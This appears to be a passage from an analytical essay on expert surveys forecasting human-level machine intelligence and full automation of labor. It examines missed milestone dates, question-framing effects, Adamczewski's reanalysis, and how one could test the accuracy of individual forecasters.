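The respondents don't seem to have thought of HLMI as the last task. In 2016 they expected it in 2061, but they expected machines to take over the job of AI researcher in 2096 at the earliest. In 2023 they expected HLMI three years before AI solved a long-standing mathematical problem, and before machines could replace surgeons. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do everything a surgeon does, so HLMI should not come first. The logical point about what HLMI requires still holds, but these answers suggest that people answered the HLMI question from a general impression of the field, so a general error about the speed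 of progress could have affected their forecast after all.

Early success on some tasks could also bring the last one forward, because AI that takes over much of AI research may speed up work on the remaining tasks. Grace and colleagues asked about a strong version of this argument, in which AI does nearly all research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent in 2022 and 2023 thought there was about an even chance that the argument was broadly correct. Early progress on programming and machine learning research is therefore probably better evidence for an earlier HLMI date than early progress on songs or essays.

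### When the hardest task comes early

Someone who accepts the last-task point can still argue for an earlier date by considering only the milestones expected last. Respondents expected the theorems milestone to take the longest of the 32, and only slightly less time than HLMI. They apparently thought research mathematics would be one of the last things machines mastered. If the hardest tasks determine when HLMI arrives, then the theorems milestone is the most informative one, and robots' slow progress at laundry matters little.

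This argument assumes that respondents knew which tasks were hardest and were wrong only about the pace. If so, AI should have reached the other 31 milestones before the one on theorems, because respondents expected all of them sooner. But nine of the 31 have not been met even in part, including Angry Birds, which respondents expected first. Lack of effort could explain some of the nine, because laboratories have had little reason to attempt them, but it doesn't explain why robots still don't fold laundry to the full standard.

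The record fits better with the idea that respondents misjudged which tasks are hard for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's perception and movement. Respondents may have assumed that mathematics would be hard for machines because it is hard for people, which is the mistake Ding described for running and folding shirts.

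If so, the last task before HLMI may be one that nobody in 2016 thought of as difficult, and we can't tell from the early theorems when AI will be able to do it. But a respondent who thought HLMI would have to wait for mathematics should now move her HLMI date earlier, to when she expects the next task she considers hard. If she expected mathematics in 2061 and that next task in 2055, her HLMI date moves by only six years.

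The theorems milestone isn't fully met either, because nobody has shown that AI chooses worthwhile theorems by itself. If choosing the question is the hard part of research, the task researchers expected to take longest may still be far off.

### The 10% dates

The HLMI forecasts can already be checked a little, because each aggregate curve also has a date by which HLMI has a 10% chance of existing. Grace and colleagues give these dates for both general questions.

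| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |

The first of these dates has passed without HLMI. A single task that people still do better is enough to show this, and there are many, such as folding clothes at a shop worker's speed and wiring a house.

The fact that HLMI had not arrived by 2025 is almost no evidence against the 2016 forecast, which gave that outcome a 90% chance. A sceptic who had given HLMI only a 1% chance of arriving by then would have given the same outcome a 99% chance, so the result favours the sceptic over the survey by a factor of just 1.1. It favours the survey by a factor of nine over someone who had given HLMI a 90% chance of arriving by 2025.

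The missed date does justify a small adjustment. The 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2061, and 10 of those 50 percentage points belonged to the years up to 2025. With those years gone, the chance by 2061 falls to

(0.50 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10) ≈ 44%

if nothing else has changed. This pushes the 50% year later, whereas the mathematics results push it earlier.

The 2023 answers that put HLMI soonest also haven't been proved wrong so far. In AI Impacts' published raw figures, the 15th percentile answer to the HLMI question was a 10% chance within two years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within seven (by 2030). About one respondent in seven expected HLMI at least that soon. If it hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, those forecasts will start to look poor. Rescaling by the theorems milestone puts HLMI in 2027, so that forecast can be checked sooner.

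### How large a correction is compared with the noise

Even a well-chosen correction would be small next to the differences that come from how the organisers asked the question and whom they asked.

| What differs | Earlier date | Later date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing of the HLMI question, 2023 | 2040 | 2057 | 17 years |
| Tasks (HLMI) or occupations (FAOL), 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
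| First degree in Asia or in North America, HLMI in 2016 | 2046 | 2090 | 44 years |
| HLMI in 2016 with and without the lenient correction | 2053 | 2061 | 8 years |

In the raw 2023 answers, the median respondent asked to name a year gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years. Among those asked for probabilities at fixed years, the median chance was 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40. Other respondents were asked about automating all occupations in the same fixed-years format, and their median chance was 10% within 50 years.

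Random assignment should have given the groups similar views on average, but the question's framing changed the typical wait for HLMI by a factor of two, and asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the wait by a factor of nearly four. A correction of 0.8 is too small to matter much when nobody knows which uncorrected date to apply it to.

The surveys are still useful for following changes in opinion. In 2023 even the fixed-years group expected HLMI in 34 years, while the 2022 forecast, which combined both framings, was 37 years. Framing can't explain that shift, because the organisers used both framings in both years.

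### Why full automation is so much later than HLMI

Grace and colleagues call the gap between HLMI and FAOL surprising, since being able to do every task seems to imply being able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. They don't know what causes the gap, but their preprint lists several possible explanations, each with different implications for correcting the FAOL date.

The HLMI and FAOL questions may be two framings of the same event. If so, 2047 and 2116 are two poor measurements of one opinion, and any correction that applies to HLMI also applies to FAOL. Quoting 2116 as a separate forecast would then make little sense.

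The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts may also exist because respondents expect something to disrupt science, such as a major war. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that this won't happen. In the 2023 results, the chance of HLMI reaches 80% by 2110, about when the chance of FAOL reaches 50%. For disruption alone to explain that difference, respondents would have to see nearly a 40% chance of one that holds automation back until the next century. Ten years of progress on tasks is weak evidence about wars over the next ninety years, so the milestones can't be used to correct that part of the forecast.

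The order of the questions may also matter. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when four occupations would be automated and then named one they thought would be among the last. This may have made them more careful, or it may have fixed their attention on an unusually hard case. Their FAOL forecasts seem to follow their forecasts for the occupation they named. Between 2022 and 2023, in the fixed-probabilities framing, the expected wait fell by about 32 years for that occupation and about 38 for FAOL, but only 12 for HLMI. This is weak evidence because the confidence intervals are very wide (5 to 59 years for the named occupation).

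If people base their FAOL date on the last occupation to be automated, they are applying the last-task logic that the HLMI respondents seem to ignore. FAOL would then be the better considered forecast, and the HLMI date might need to be later. The occupation forecasts would provide the most relevant record, but the first of them, for truck drivers, isn't due until 2027.

Grace and colleagues also suspect, from testing the questions, that some people include physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. HLMI would then be mainly a forecast about thinking, and the mathematics milestones would be a reason to move it earlier. FAOL would depend on robots, whose record is mixed, so there would be no clear reason to move it. But physical work can't be the main reason for the late FAOL date, because respondents in 2016 and 2023 expected machines to replace surgeons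 before AI researchers, who do hardly any manual work.

Finally, some respondents may have forecast when employers would replace all workers with machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. Adoption can lag far behind feasibility, as when a manufacturer asked Aurora to put a person back in its driverless trucks. If this is the explanation, correcting the FAOL date would require a record of how quickly companies adopt machines that already work, rather than a list of what machines can do.

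The organisers could easily distinguish between some of these explanations by telling half of the FAOL respondents to assume that science continues undisturbed, and asking the other half the FAOL question before the four occupations instead of after them. Until someone does this, it seems better to leave the FAOL date uncorrected and treat it as a sign of how unsettled these opinions are.

### A date from the respondents' own progress

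Grace and colleagues also estimated the time to human-level performance indirectly. They asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, for how long, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area covered a quarter of the distance in 5 years, the whole distance would take 5 ÷ 0.25 = 20 years at that pace. The median result was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years that respondents gave when asked directly about HLMI and far from the 93 years they gave for FAOL.

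The formula as printed counts from when the person started working in the area, so the person in this example would have 15 years left. If the analysts didn't subtract the years already worked, the median wait from 2023 would be several years shorter than 19.

The method also assumes a constant pace of progress. In 2023, 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and only 17% said the first half. This also suggests that 19 years is too long. But the figure is for the median area, so about half of the areas would still be short of human level at that date, and HLMI requires all of them. Grace and colleagues point out that no particular share of areas has to reach human level before AI as a whole does, partly because some areas are methods, such as reinforcement learning, and others are abilities, such as speech recognition.

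The estimate relies on respondents' descriptions of the past, so it avoids one weakness of the direct forecasts, which require them to imagine the future. But respondents still have to judge how much more progress is needed, and their record on mathematics and laundry suggests that they find this hard.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

In December 2024 AI Impacts published Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers. He made two changes that substantially affect the dates. He pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, because he considered both questions to be about nearly the same event, and he took the median of the individual curves at each date instead of the mean.

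| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His table has 2110 as the 50% year for FAOL, although his text repeats the published 2116.)

In the earlier example of Ann, Ben and Cleo, Ben's curve is always in the middle, so the median forecast is his. At year 10 it is 31%, below the mean of 39%. It reaches 50% at 15 years, compared with 13.5 for the mean. By year 35 the median is 90% and the mean only 82%, because Cleo's low forecast still pulls the mean down. Adamczewski found the same pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations. The median starts lower than the mean and ends higher, so it makes the group look more certain.

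The 80% date for full automation of labor (FAOL) can fall from 2843 to 2103 when the answers to the two questions are pooled and the median is used instead of the mean. This can happen because a minority who think full automation is extremely remote can hold the mean below 80% for centuries, but they have little effect on the median. Adamczewski rated his confidence that using the median was an improvement as "very low", and his confidence in pooling the two questions as moderate.

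He also replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three of a respondent's points. The gamma curves had fitted more than 15% of the answers very badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The aggregate forecast hardly changed, so the choice of curve is a minor problem compared with the wording of the questions.

His most useful finding for correcting these dates may be how much respondents disagree. In the pooled answers, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, one large group answered near 0% and another near 100%. The 50% year of 2116 is roughly where these two groups balance, and few respondents may hold that view. If the group near 0% is wrong and the group near 100% is right, moving the average by a few years would not correct the mistaken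 forecasts.

Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported an HLMI or FAOL date. Six gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two. The online post *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told* used his work to argue for later dates and offered a bet to people who expect AI much sooner than the median expert. But the shift from 2047 to 2073 comes mostly from giving FAOL equal weight, so the reanalysis is not independent evidence that HLMI is further away. Someone who thinks the FAOL respondents misread their question has no reason to adopt the later date.

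### Did the better forecasters expect HLMI sooner?

A more direct test would check whether the people who best predicted the task milestones also gave earlier HLMI dates. If they did, that would be a better reason to move the forecast than any rescaling. In 2017, Grace and colleagues wrote that the near-term milestones would provide evidence about the reliability of individual experts.

Nobody seems to have published such a test. Grace and colleagues analysed who expected HLMI sooner by gender, citations, seniority, framing and region. In a similar analysis of the 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress*, people who had to name a year gave waits 57% shorter than those who had to give probabilities. Neither analysis could have included accuracy on the tasks, because most of the task forecasts weren't due yet.

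The test is difficult because each person forecast only a few tasks. The 352 respondents in 2016 gave about 1,200 task forecasts, or three to four each, which is far too few to tell whether a particular person is a good forecaster. Only 31 people dated the theorems milestone, and since roughly three quarters of respondents got the HLMI question, perhaps 23 of them answered both.

A few tasks per person may be enough to find a strong pattern across the whole group. Suppose a stable personal trait, such as skill or optimism, explains a tenth of the variation in people's errors on any single task. If that trait had a correlation of 0.5 with their HLMI dates, the measured correlation would be only about 0.26, because a score based on so few tasks is unreliable. Detecting that would take about 115 people, and 259 answered the HLMI question in 2016. Detecting a true correlation of 0.2 would take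 about 700 people.

The 2023 survey, with 1,714 usable HLMI forecasts and four tasks per respondent, is large enough to detect the weaker pattern, but too few of its task forecasts have come due. Analysts would also have to compare each person with others who dated the same task. Otherwise, someone who gives early dates for everything would look very accurate if asked about theorems and very inaccurate if asked about Angry Birds.
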